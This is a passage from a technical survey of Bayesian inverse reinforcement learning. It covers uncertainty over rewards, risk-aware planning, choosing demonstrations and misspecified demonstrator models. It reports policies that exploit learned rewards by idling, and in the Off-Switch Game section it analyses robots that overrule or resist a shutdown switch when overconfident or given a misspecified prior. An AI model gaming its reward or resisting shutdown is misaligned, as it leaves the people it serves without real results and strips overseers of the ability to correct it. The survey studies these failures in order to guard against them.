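They also computed cautious policies, which maximise the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior. For QVIRL, caution changed the worst-tenth return under the reference posterior only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. With ValueWalk's more accurate posterior, caution raised the worst-tenth return from 59.9 to 62.1 without lowering the score under the true reward. This suggests that QVIRL describes the middle of the posterior better than its extremes.

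Caution had a clearer effect in a small grid where the learner knew the reward of every cell except one. Under the mean reward, a shortcut through the unknown cell had a value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When the learner planned with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7, so the learner went around.

QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were also good enough for choosing useful demonstrations. On the random grids, each method chose the starting states for up to 30 short demonstrations. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, two rules for choosing starting states both did much better than choosing at random.

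### From pixels

QVIRL also learned two Atari games from images, with 20 demonstrations per game. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Brown and colleagues had earlier computed posteriors over Atari rewards, but they used preferences and frozen features.

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
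|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's and IQ-Learn's scores differ by less than the margin of error in both games, so adding a posterior did not noticeably harm performance. Pong is not a demanding test, though, since behavioural cloning did almost as well without inferring a reward.

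The log-likelihoods measure how well each method predicted actions in demonstrations it had not trained on. QVIRL's are much higher, but Bajgar and colleagues calculated them with a formula that allows for uncertain Q-values, which makes predictions less extreme, whereas they used single estimates of the Q-values for the other methods. Both games offer six actions, so if the figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, guessing uniformly would score −1.79, better than any of the four methods. A method with such a low score can still play well, because some of Pong's actions have the same effect, and confidently predicting one of them lowers the score when the demonstrator picks another. The figures don't show that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate in Atari, and there is no reference posterior to check it against.

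The prior also required some knowledge of the games. Bajgar and colleagues built it from several measures of similarity between images, including one for movement, and weighted them by hand for each game. Training times were modest, at up to 15 minutes on one processor core for the smaller tasks, and about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor.

In their main tests, Bajgar and colleagues took all the demonstrations from simulated agents that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, and they gave the learner the correct β. They tried wrong values only in one extra experiment, on grids. They also ran the rival methods themselves, including an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks. They left the ensemble out of the calibration test, so it is unclear how much of QVIRL's advantage a few ordinary networks could match.

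### What only neural methods have handled

These results weaken the objection that Bayesian IRL takes too much computation for anything but toy problems. But they are on far smaller problems than Google's route system, which has 200 million states. Bajgar and colleagues also cite work in which IRL with a single learned reward controlled vehicles in heavy traffic. No Bayesian method described here has been tested on a comparable problem.

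Neural methods also have an advantage when actions are continuous. GAIL and IQ-Learn trained a simulated human body with 17 controlled joints. QVIRL needs a finite list of actions because it has to compare them all to find the highest value. With only five settings per joint, that list would contain about 763 billion combinations. ValueWalk can sample from a continuous range of actions, but according to its paper, simple sampling works only when actions have few dimensions.

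## When knowing the uncertainty changes what the learner does

A learner may not need the full posterior over rewards, even if it can compute one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can minimise its expected loss by planning with the posterior mean as if it were the true reward.

### Why the mean can be enough

The proof starts from an equation in Ng and Russell's analysis. For a fixed policy π, the values of all the states are

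V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where P_π contains the transition probabilities under π. The matrix doesn't depend on the reward, so the value of each state is a weighted sum of the rewards, V(s) = c·R, where c is the row of the matrix for s. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[c·R] = c·E[R].

The left-hand side is the policy's expected value under the uncertain reward, and the right-hand side is its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value. The learner's loss is the best possible value under the true reward minus the value of the learner's policy under that reward. The best possible value doesn't depend on the policy the learner chooses, so the optimal policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss.

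Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses in different states, but their proof covers only the sum. If the combined loss is instead the largest loss in any state, the best policy can also depend on whether large losses in different states occur under the same reward function.

Suppose a robot has to put a cat's bed by the window or by the radiator, and its posterior contains three possible rewards.

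| The cat's attitude to heat | Probability | Reward by the radiator | Reward by the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves it | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Likes it | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Hates it | 4% | −40 | 5 |

The mean reward is 7.76 by the radiator and 5 by the window, so the robot should choose the radiator. If it cares only about the average result and can't gather more evidence, the other details of the posterior make no difference.

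Methods that return a single reward can still lead to the wrong choice, because that reward is usually not the mean. If the cat's hatred of heat were worth −120 instead of −40, the mean for the radiator would fall to 4.56 and the window would be the better choice. A robot that knew only the most probable reward would still choose the radiator. Finding the mean usually requires computing the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir needed their sampler.

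### Avoiding the worst outcomes

A risk-averse learner gives up some expected reward to avoid very bad outcomes, so it needs to know how the rewards are spread around the mean. Two common measures of risk come from finance. The 5% value at risk is the 5th percentile of the return, which is 6 by the radiator because the chance of anything worse is 4%. The 5% conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst 5% of cases, here (4 × −40 + 1 × 6)/5 = −30.8. Value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are, so a robot that maximises it still chooses the radiator, since 6 is more than the window's 5. A robot that maximises conditional value at risk chooses the window.

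These measures can also show how far to trust a policy before anyone uses it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. Their method puts an upper bound on how much worse a policy is than the best one:

1. Sample many rewards from the posterior, scaling each so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1, which puts all the losses on the same scale.
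2. For each sampled reward, compute the difference between the best possible value and the policy's value.
3. Sort these losses and take a high percentile, with an allowance for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This bound assumes the samples are independent, but successive steps of a random walk are not.

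On 200 random grids, this gave an average bound of 0.94 from a single demonstration and 0.13 from nine. The true loss was within the bound 98% of the time. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, based on feature expectations, would have required 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.94. The comparison favours the posterior-based bound, because the earlier bound holds for any true weights, while Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the learner's own prior. The bounds were often too low in a further test, where the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the learner assumed the demonstrator was almost perfect.

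They also compared three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The bound from feature counts ranks the safe policy last. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the safe policy's preference for the right lane is the largest mismatch with the demonstration, and the bound allows for the possibility that only lanes matter. The posterior gives that possibility little weight because it doesn't explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

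### Choosing what to ask

A learner that can ask for more demonstrations also needs more than the mean reward. Before placing the bed, the robot could watch the cat near a radiator for an evening. If this revealed the true reward, the robot would choose the window in the 4% of cases where the cat hates heat, and its expected reward would rise from 7.76 to 9.56. If the robot had already been certain that the radiator was worth 7.76, watching would not have raised its expected reward.

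Calculating the value of every possible question this way is usually too slow, because the learner would have to repeat the inference and planning for every possible answer. A common substitute is the expected information gain,

E[ log P(τ | R) − log P(τ) ],

where the average runs over the rewards in the posterior and the trajectories τ that the demonstrator might produce under each of them. P(τ) is the average of P(τ | R) over the posterior. Take the observer who thinks it equally likely that a cat prefers sun or shade, which is one bit of uncertainty. Watching the cat's first move from the shade provides 0.13 bits on average if β = 1 and 0.91 bits if β = 5, since a reliable demonstrator is more informative.

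A simpler rule is to request a demonstration wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this rule failing on a grid with a jail cell that the agent could never leave. All actions in the cell were equally useless, so the demonstrator chose among them at random. A learner following the rule requested a demonstration there every time and learned nothing, because every reward function predicts the same random behaviour in the cell and the information gain is therefore zero. Learners that maximised information gain found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations on all 16 versions of the grid.

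Information about the reward isn't always useful for acting. If a learner already knows that a cat prefers the sofa to the floor, finding out by how much may not change any decision. The same paper therefore proposes PAC-EIG, which targets information about the learner's mistakes. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the policy's return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. PAC-EIG compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative and classifies it as correct, nearly correct or wrong. The learner then requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these classifications.

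Asking about the size of the total loss would not work as well. Suppose one action is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of the two is which. Choosing between them at random is worth −25 on average, so the learner picks the action worth 0. It then knows that it is losing 50 compared with the best action. A demonstration could show the learner how to avoid this loss, but would provide no information about its size.

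PAC-EIG comes with a proof that the learner will eventually reach its target, even if the demonstrator makes Boltzmann-type mistakes. The guarantee is far too loose for planning. For one of the paper's test grids, with 100 states and five actions, the formula allows about 9 trillion questions. A variant that gives more weight to states that the policy often visits reached the target within 50 questions.

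*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces ActiveVaR, a method that uses risk to choose which demonstrations to request. It computes the 95th percentile of the policy's loss, called the value at risk, from each starting state. The learner then asks for a demonstration from the state where this value is highest, and can stop asking once the highest value is below a chosen threshold, such as 5% of the best possible return. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses value at risk to judge whether a learner has enough demonstrations.

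In one experiment, a robot learned where to put a vase. A single demonstration in the middle of the table could mean that the vase belongs in the centre, above a cup or anywhere on the table. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest risk. This led to smaller errors than asking about random arrangements.

Brown and colleagues found that the advantage over random questions depended on the task. It was only modest on grids where almost any question was informative, and much larger on a grid with only a few informative starting states. On a similar grid where the agent could start anywhere, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to make the worst loss negligible. In another test, simulated people marked the good and bad parts of the robot's own attempts. A method based on information gain learned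 more per question than ActiveVaR, but took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

A learner that chooses its questions by risk can also choose the wrong one. Suppose a cat goes through one of two doors and then picks one of two cushions. One door is worth 2 and the other −2, and one cushion is worth 10 and the other −10, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 starting at the doors and 20 starting at the cushions, so a learner using ActiveVaR asks about the doors. If it is equally likely to start at either point, the answer reduces its expected loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the cushions would have reduced it to 1.

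*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar example, but still rates ActiveVaR as a strong option. ActiveVaR did about as well as the information-gain methods on grids where the agent could start anywhere, but the weighted version of PAC-EIG did much better on larger grids with only two starting states. Both kinds of question depend on a reasonably accurate posterior. Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL's posterior was good enough for questions chosen with it to beat random ones in Lunar Lander.

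### Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX, the method that Brown and colleagues applied to Atari games in 2020, avoids planning for every candidate reward by learning from preferences between demonstrations. If someone prefers trajectory τ_j to τ_i, the likelihood of a reward R is

exp(β·R(τ_j)) / [exp(β·R(τ_i)) + exp(β·R(τ_j))],

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Computing this only requires adding up rewards.

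The method first trains a network to turn each short sequence of game images into 64 features. So that the features capture more than the few available preferences, the network learns several tasks at once:

- working out which action connects two moments in the game
- predicting what will happen next
- estimating how much time separates two moments
- reconstructing the images
- predicting which trajectory the person prefers

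Training then stops, and the features φ(s) stay fixed. The reward is their weighted sum, w·φ(s), and a random walk samples weight vectors w of length 1. The total reward of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features. The learner computes Φ once for each demonstration, so testing a new w takes only a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimate that ordinary Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours per sample on a graphics processor. Evaluating a policy under every sampled reward also takes little computation, because the learner measures the policy's average features only once.

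The table shows average game scores. T-REX learns a single reward network from the same preferences. GAIL can't use preferences, so it received ten demonstrations comparable to the best one.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX (mean reward) | Bayesian REX (most probable reward) | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
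| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Bayesian REX policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in every game, because the preferences show which changes improve play. They did better than T-REX in three games and worse in two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior, because Bayesian REX also trained its features on more tasks than T-REX did. Policies trained on the mean reward did much better than those trained on the most probable reward in Enduro, but the two scored similarly in Breakout.

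### Catching policies that exploit the reward

A posterior may also reveal when a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. In several Atari games, good players survive longer, so a learned reward function may assign a small positive value to every moment of survival. An agent that does nothing can then get a high predicted return in games where idling keeps it alive. Brown and colleagues compared such idle policies with policies that played the game. The partly trained policies in the table had learned from the true game score.

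| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5% value at risk | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout | From the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy does well on mean return but poorly on value at risk, which reveals the problem. In Seaquest, this check fails because nearly all the sampled rewards give idling a high return, and a posterior can reveal a problem only if its rewards differ on the policy's return. In Breakout, the idle policy has a better value at risk than an excellent policy that scored 401. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the posterior contained little evidence about play at that level.

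New rankings corrected both mistakes. When Brown and colleagues added one idle trajectory in Seaquest and ranked it below the others, the idle policy's mean fell to −321.7. In Breakout, they added one trajectory from each policy, and the good policy's value at risk rose to 289.1 while the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The posterior was therefore most useful for flagging policies for a person to check.

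An ensemble of five T-REX networks takes less compute and did better on this test, giving the idle policy the lowest mean return in all five games, including Seaquest. But in Breakout it rated two excellent policies far below four weak ones, and in Seaquest it rated the weakest of the partly trained policies highest. Dropout failed to flag the idle policy in three games.

### When the designer's reward meets a new environment

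The theorem about the mean still holds in a new environment, as long as the learner averages the rewards themselves. But a single reward function that worked as well as the mean in the old environment may not work in the new one, as with the windowsill cat's shaped reward. The risk is greatest when the new environment contains something the evidence never covered.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to handwritten rewards. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definitive statement of it. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The designer never thought of lava, so the written reward gives it a weight of zero, and a robot that took the reward literally would treat lava as harmless.

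Let w be the designer's true weights and φ̃ the feature expectations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The method assumes that the designer chooses a written reward with probability proportional to

exp(β·w·φ̃).

Designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. That environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the true weight of lava has no effect on the likelihood. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior.

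Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a short cut across three cells of lava saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and the prior for lava's reward is uniform between −10 and 10. The mean is zero, so a risk-neutral robot takes the short cut. A robot that plans for the worst reward in its posterior goes around, because crossing the lava could lose it 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of cautious planning in their experiments, and their robots entered lava much less often than ones that took the written reward literally.

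The drawback of caution is that the robot would also avoid a harmless new carpet. The learner also has to measure all the candidate rewards against a common baseline, such as the behaviour from training. Otherwise, adding a constant to one candidate can change which one counts as the worst, even though it doesn't change which behaviour that candidate favours.

### Deferring to people

Uncertainty about rewards may also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off, as Russell's principles suggest. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) makes this argument precise. In a simple version, a robot can move a sleeping cat to a warmer room, which is worth 2 if the cat would like it and −2 if it wouldn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

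| Choice | Robot is 70% sure the move is good | Robot is 97% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.80 | 1.88 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who is always right | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Defer to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time | 1.20 | 1.74 |

If the owner is always right, they allow the move when it is good and stop it when it is bad. A robot that defers therefore gets the average of max(U, 0), where U is the value of the move. This is never worse than acting without asking, which gives the average of U, or not acting, which gives zero. Deferring is strictly better than both whenever U could be either positive or negative, but a robot that is certain of its reward gains nothing by deferring.

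The main objection is that the incentive disappears as the robot learns. In this example, deferring to a fallible owner is better only while the robot is more likely to be wrong than the owner. A robot that is 97% confident does better to ignore an owner who makes mistakes 10% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot that has learned all it can from people has no further use for their corrections.

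Defenders can reply that a well-informed machine should behave this way. A toddler, for example, should not be able to stop a self-driving car on a motorway. If the robot's 97% estimate is accurate, overruling the owner produces better results on average.

That reply assumes that the posterior is accurate. Suppose the robot is 97% sure that the move is good, and the owner presses the switch. By Bayes' rule, the press raises the robot's probability that the move is bad from 3% to 22%, so it would still prefer to carry on. A second, independent press would raise the probability to 71%, and the robot would then prefer to stop. But if the robot's prior rules out the possibility that the cat dislikes being moved, no number of presses will have any effect, because the robot will treat each one as a mistake by the owner. In 2018, Ryan Carey gave examples of this kind, where a programmer's error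 in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

A broader prior helps because a robot that considers more possible rewards is less likely to exclude the true one and usually takes longer to become confident. However, the designer still has to think of the right possibilities. The ambiguity of rewards also offers limited protection. Observed behaviour can leave a robot permanently uncertain about its reward, but if all the remaining candidates recommend the same action, the robot has no reason to defer before taking it.

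Another option is to build an off switch that works whatever the robot believes. Even a system with a single learned reward and no posterior can have one. But a capable system that is certain of its reward may have an incentive to stop people from reaching the switch, while one with well-founded doubts has a reason not to interfere.

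## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Cautious planning, well-chosen questions and deference to people all depend on a roughly accurate posterior, which in turn depends on the behavioural model. In the earlier example of the cat with two cushions, A and B, suppose the owner puts the cat down on A every evening, and on 73% of evenings it is too sleepy to move. On the other evenings it chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and its reward for B is 1 higher than for A. The cat then spends about 80% of its nights on A.

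A Bayesian learner whose model omits the owner's habit treats every night as a free choice. After ten nights, eight of them on A, it still assigns a 3% probability to the cat preferring B. After 1,000 nights, 800 of them on A, its posterior for r_A − r_B is 1.38 ± 0.08, so the extra data has made it practically certain, wrongly, that the cat prefers A. A neural learner with the same likelihood makes the same error, returning 1.39, but gives no measure of confidence. The Bayesian learner's false certainty is an additional danger, because a robot that relies on it has no reason to ask about B.

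A behavioural model is misspecified when it differs from how the demonstrator really behaves. The Boltzmann model allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A learner that models all mistakes as random can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

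### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a demonstrator's mistakes along with its reward, which would otherwise be an obvious remedy for a wrong model. In their terms, a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the demonstrator's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer who knows the whole policy π has to split it into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

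Every reward function is then possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π. For a cat that always goes to the sun, the possible splits include:

- a rational planner with a reward for sun
- an anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing it can, with a reward for shade
- an indifferent planner, which goes to the sun out of habit, with a reward of zero everywhere
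- a greedy planner, which looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever the cat does next and 0 for anything else.

When the behavioural model is correct, watching the demonstrator in other environments can reduce the ambiguity of the reward. This may not help when the demonstrator's rationality is also unknown, since a rational cat that likes sun and an anti-rational cat that likes shade behave identically everywhere. Acting on the wrong combination of reward and rationality can also cause a very large loss. Whatever policy a machine adopts, its loss under at least one of the possible rewards is at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

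Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour, as scientists often do, does not reliably recover the demonstrator's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. With a few more instructions, the shortest program for the true pair can run the planner on the reward, store the resulting policy as a habit, and set the reward to zero. Explaining the behaviour as pure habit therefore never takes a much longer program than the true explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so an explanation in which the demonstrator wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the true one.

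These proofs don't quite establish that a preference for simplicity picks the wrong split. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits would make the habit explanation a million times less likely than the true one. The prior favours the habit only if the true split needs a considerably longer program, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. The true split has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and how people assess their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

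The result rules out learning rewards from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone, but practical methods don't try to do this. Assuming that the cat does better than chance at getting what it wants is enough to exclude the anti-rational planner. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake, and hope that a few of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

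In some narrow problems, a learner does not need to assume that people decide optimally. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to take a limping cat to the vet. Each person weighs one kind of mistake (a wasted trip) against another (an untreated injury). The paper gives conditions under which a learner can identify this trade-off exactly, even if the person's decisions are suboptimal. Greater uncertainty makes this easier, because people with very different trade-offs would all take a cat with an obviously broken leg to the vet and would differ only in doubtful cases.

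Evidence about the demonstrator's internal reasoning might also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although Bob has been betting confidently. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they go with different reasoning, so someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which reward she has. They would first have to work out what each part of that reasoning represented.

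### How much error each model tolerates

A wrong behavioural model can still lead to the right reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out when this is guaranteed for a learner with unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the set of optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
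| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α | A wrong α and some others, with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates a demonstrator who makes far more mistakes than the learner expects, but not one whose most frequent choice isn't its best, like the sleepy cat.

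None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in these can lead to dissimilar rewards. In 2023, they had presumed that the rewards would at least be similar if the errors were small.

The proof uses Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between two rewards, which removes the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution, scales both rewards to the same size, and takes half the distance between the results. Comparing the original numbers directly wouldn't work. Rewards of 1,000 and 0 for sun and shade lead to the same behaviour as 1 and 0, at least for an optimal cat, while 0.01 and −0.01 are close to −0.01 and 0.01 but express the opposite preference. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank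 all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in reverse order. The learner's error about the sleepy cat is 1. A small distance guarantees that a policy chosen for one reward loses little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

On this scale, a reward of zero everywhere is 0.5 from any reward that favours some policies over others. (Unrelated rewards are also about 0.5 apart according to the paper, but its formula gives 0.71 for rewards at right angles to each other.) Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, so its guarantee is no better than that of a learner that ignores the demonstrations and returns zero. The same is true if its transition probabilities are wrong. This is because some pairs of rewards lead to identical behaviour under the demonstrator's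 discount factor but are opposites under the learner's. The learner gets the same data for both rewards, so it has to give the same answer, and no answer can be closer than 0.5 to both.

If the shaping rewards in the windowsill cat example were ten times as large, the cat would get a bonus of 90 for jumping onto the chair and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. These cancel at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.89 they add 1 to the value of a detour over the chair, which could easily outweigh the cat's real preferences.

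The rewards needn't be so extreme when the error is in the transition probabilities. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three outcomes, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left. A learner that models the grid as not slippery predicts only straight moves, and the two functions give those moves opposite rewards.

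Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. A cat that prefers A by 0.02 chooses A 50.5% of the time, and a cat that prefers B by 0.02 chooses A 49.5% of the time. Even after 10,000 choices, a learner would mistake one cat for the other about one time in six. The mistake would hardly matter to either cat, but the distance between their rewards is still 1, because scaling the rewards to the same size removes information about how strong the preferences are.

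All these theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Restricting the learner to certain rewards, when there is good reason to do so, may exclude the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition has a reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A Bayesian prior or a network's architecture can impose such a restriction, but it helps only if it still allows the true reward.

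Experiments with models from psychology give less discouraging results than the theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The study also shows how a known bias can make a demonstrator more informative. In one example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the nearby prizes are worth, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. A learner that knows about the optimism can then infer which prize the person prefers.

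### Inferring biases along with the reward

Bayesians can respond to these problems by making the behavioural model larger. For the sleepy cat, the learner can add an unknown probability q that the cat stays where its owner put it:

P(A) = q + (1 − q) / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B.

With a uniform prior on q and the same prior on d as before, after the 1,000 nights the learner gives a probability of about 41% that the cat prefers B. The learner is no longer confident in the wrong answer, but more nights of the same kind will hardly help, because a sleepy cat that prefers B looks just like an alert one that prefers A.

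Observing nights when the owner puts the cat down on B would help. On those nights, the cat ends up on A only 7% of the time. In the enlarged model, q is the difference between 80% and 7%, so the cat stays where it was put on 73% of nights. On the other 27%, it chooses A about a quarter of the time, so it prefers B. The original model is clearly wrong, because it predicted 80% wherever the cat started.

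The new model still assumes that staying put is not a choice. An alert cat that chooses by the Boltzmann formula, prefers B by 0.57 and values staying where it is at 1.96 would produce the same two percentages. Whether a robot should leave the cat where it is or help it move to B depends on which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour can't settle this kind of question.

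In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) apply this approach to false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). A person who discounts this way may plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on the day. Such reversals never happen with the usual discount factor γ.

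In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The learner considers many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, values of k, noise levels and degrees of self-knowledge, and uses Bayes' rule to infer them all together.

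In one example, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A learner that models temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because their detour on the café trip makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% (±7 percentage points) thought that the person preferred the café. This isn't clearly different from an even split, though the researchers present it as agreement with their model. Their better evidence comes from 120 people who judged single trips after learning that the person usually went to the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Neither test compared the model's answers with anyone's known preferences, so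 the model and the human judges could have made the same mistakes.

The model also covers only the biases its designers included. Other researchers have added risk aversion and planning in stages, but assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner using hyperbolic discounting to explain why the graduate student is late with a paper might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

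### Demonstrators who are teaching

A demonstrator can also depart from the standard models on purpose. A cook who is teaching someone to prepare chicken may wash their hands with exaggerated care, to make it obvious that raw chicken shouldn't touch other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this behaviour. In their model, a teacher chooses trajectory τ with probability proportional to

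P(R | τ)^α,

where P(R | τ) is the probability that an observer who watched τ would give to the true reward R. Larger values of α mean a more careful teacher.

Two experiments had 60 participants each. In one, participants moved to a goal on a grid, and half of them had to show a partner where it was. For two of the three goals, some routes made it clear early on where the person was heading. Participants who were showing the goal took those routes on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

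In the other experiment, each colour of tile was either safe or lost the person 2 points. People doing the task took an efficient route, which often revealed little about the colours they didn't need. People showing the task walked over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, learned the rewards more accurately from people showing it than from people doing it.

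The wrong model was harmless here partly because Ho and colleagues did not allow the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have inferred that people liked the safe tiles because they went back and forth over them. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is teaching would correctly attribute the extra steps to teaching, but it could also mistake an ordinary detour for teaching.

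### Learning the planner from data

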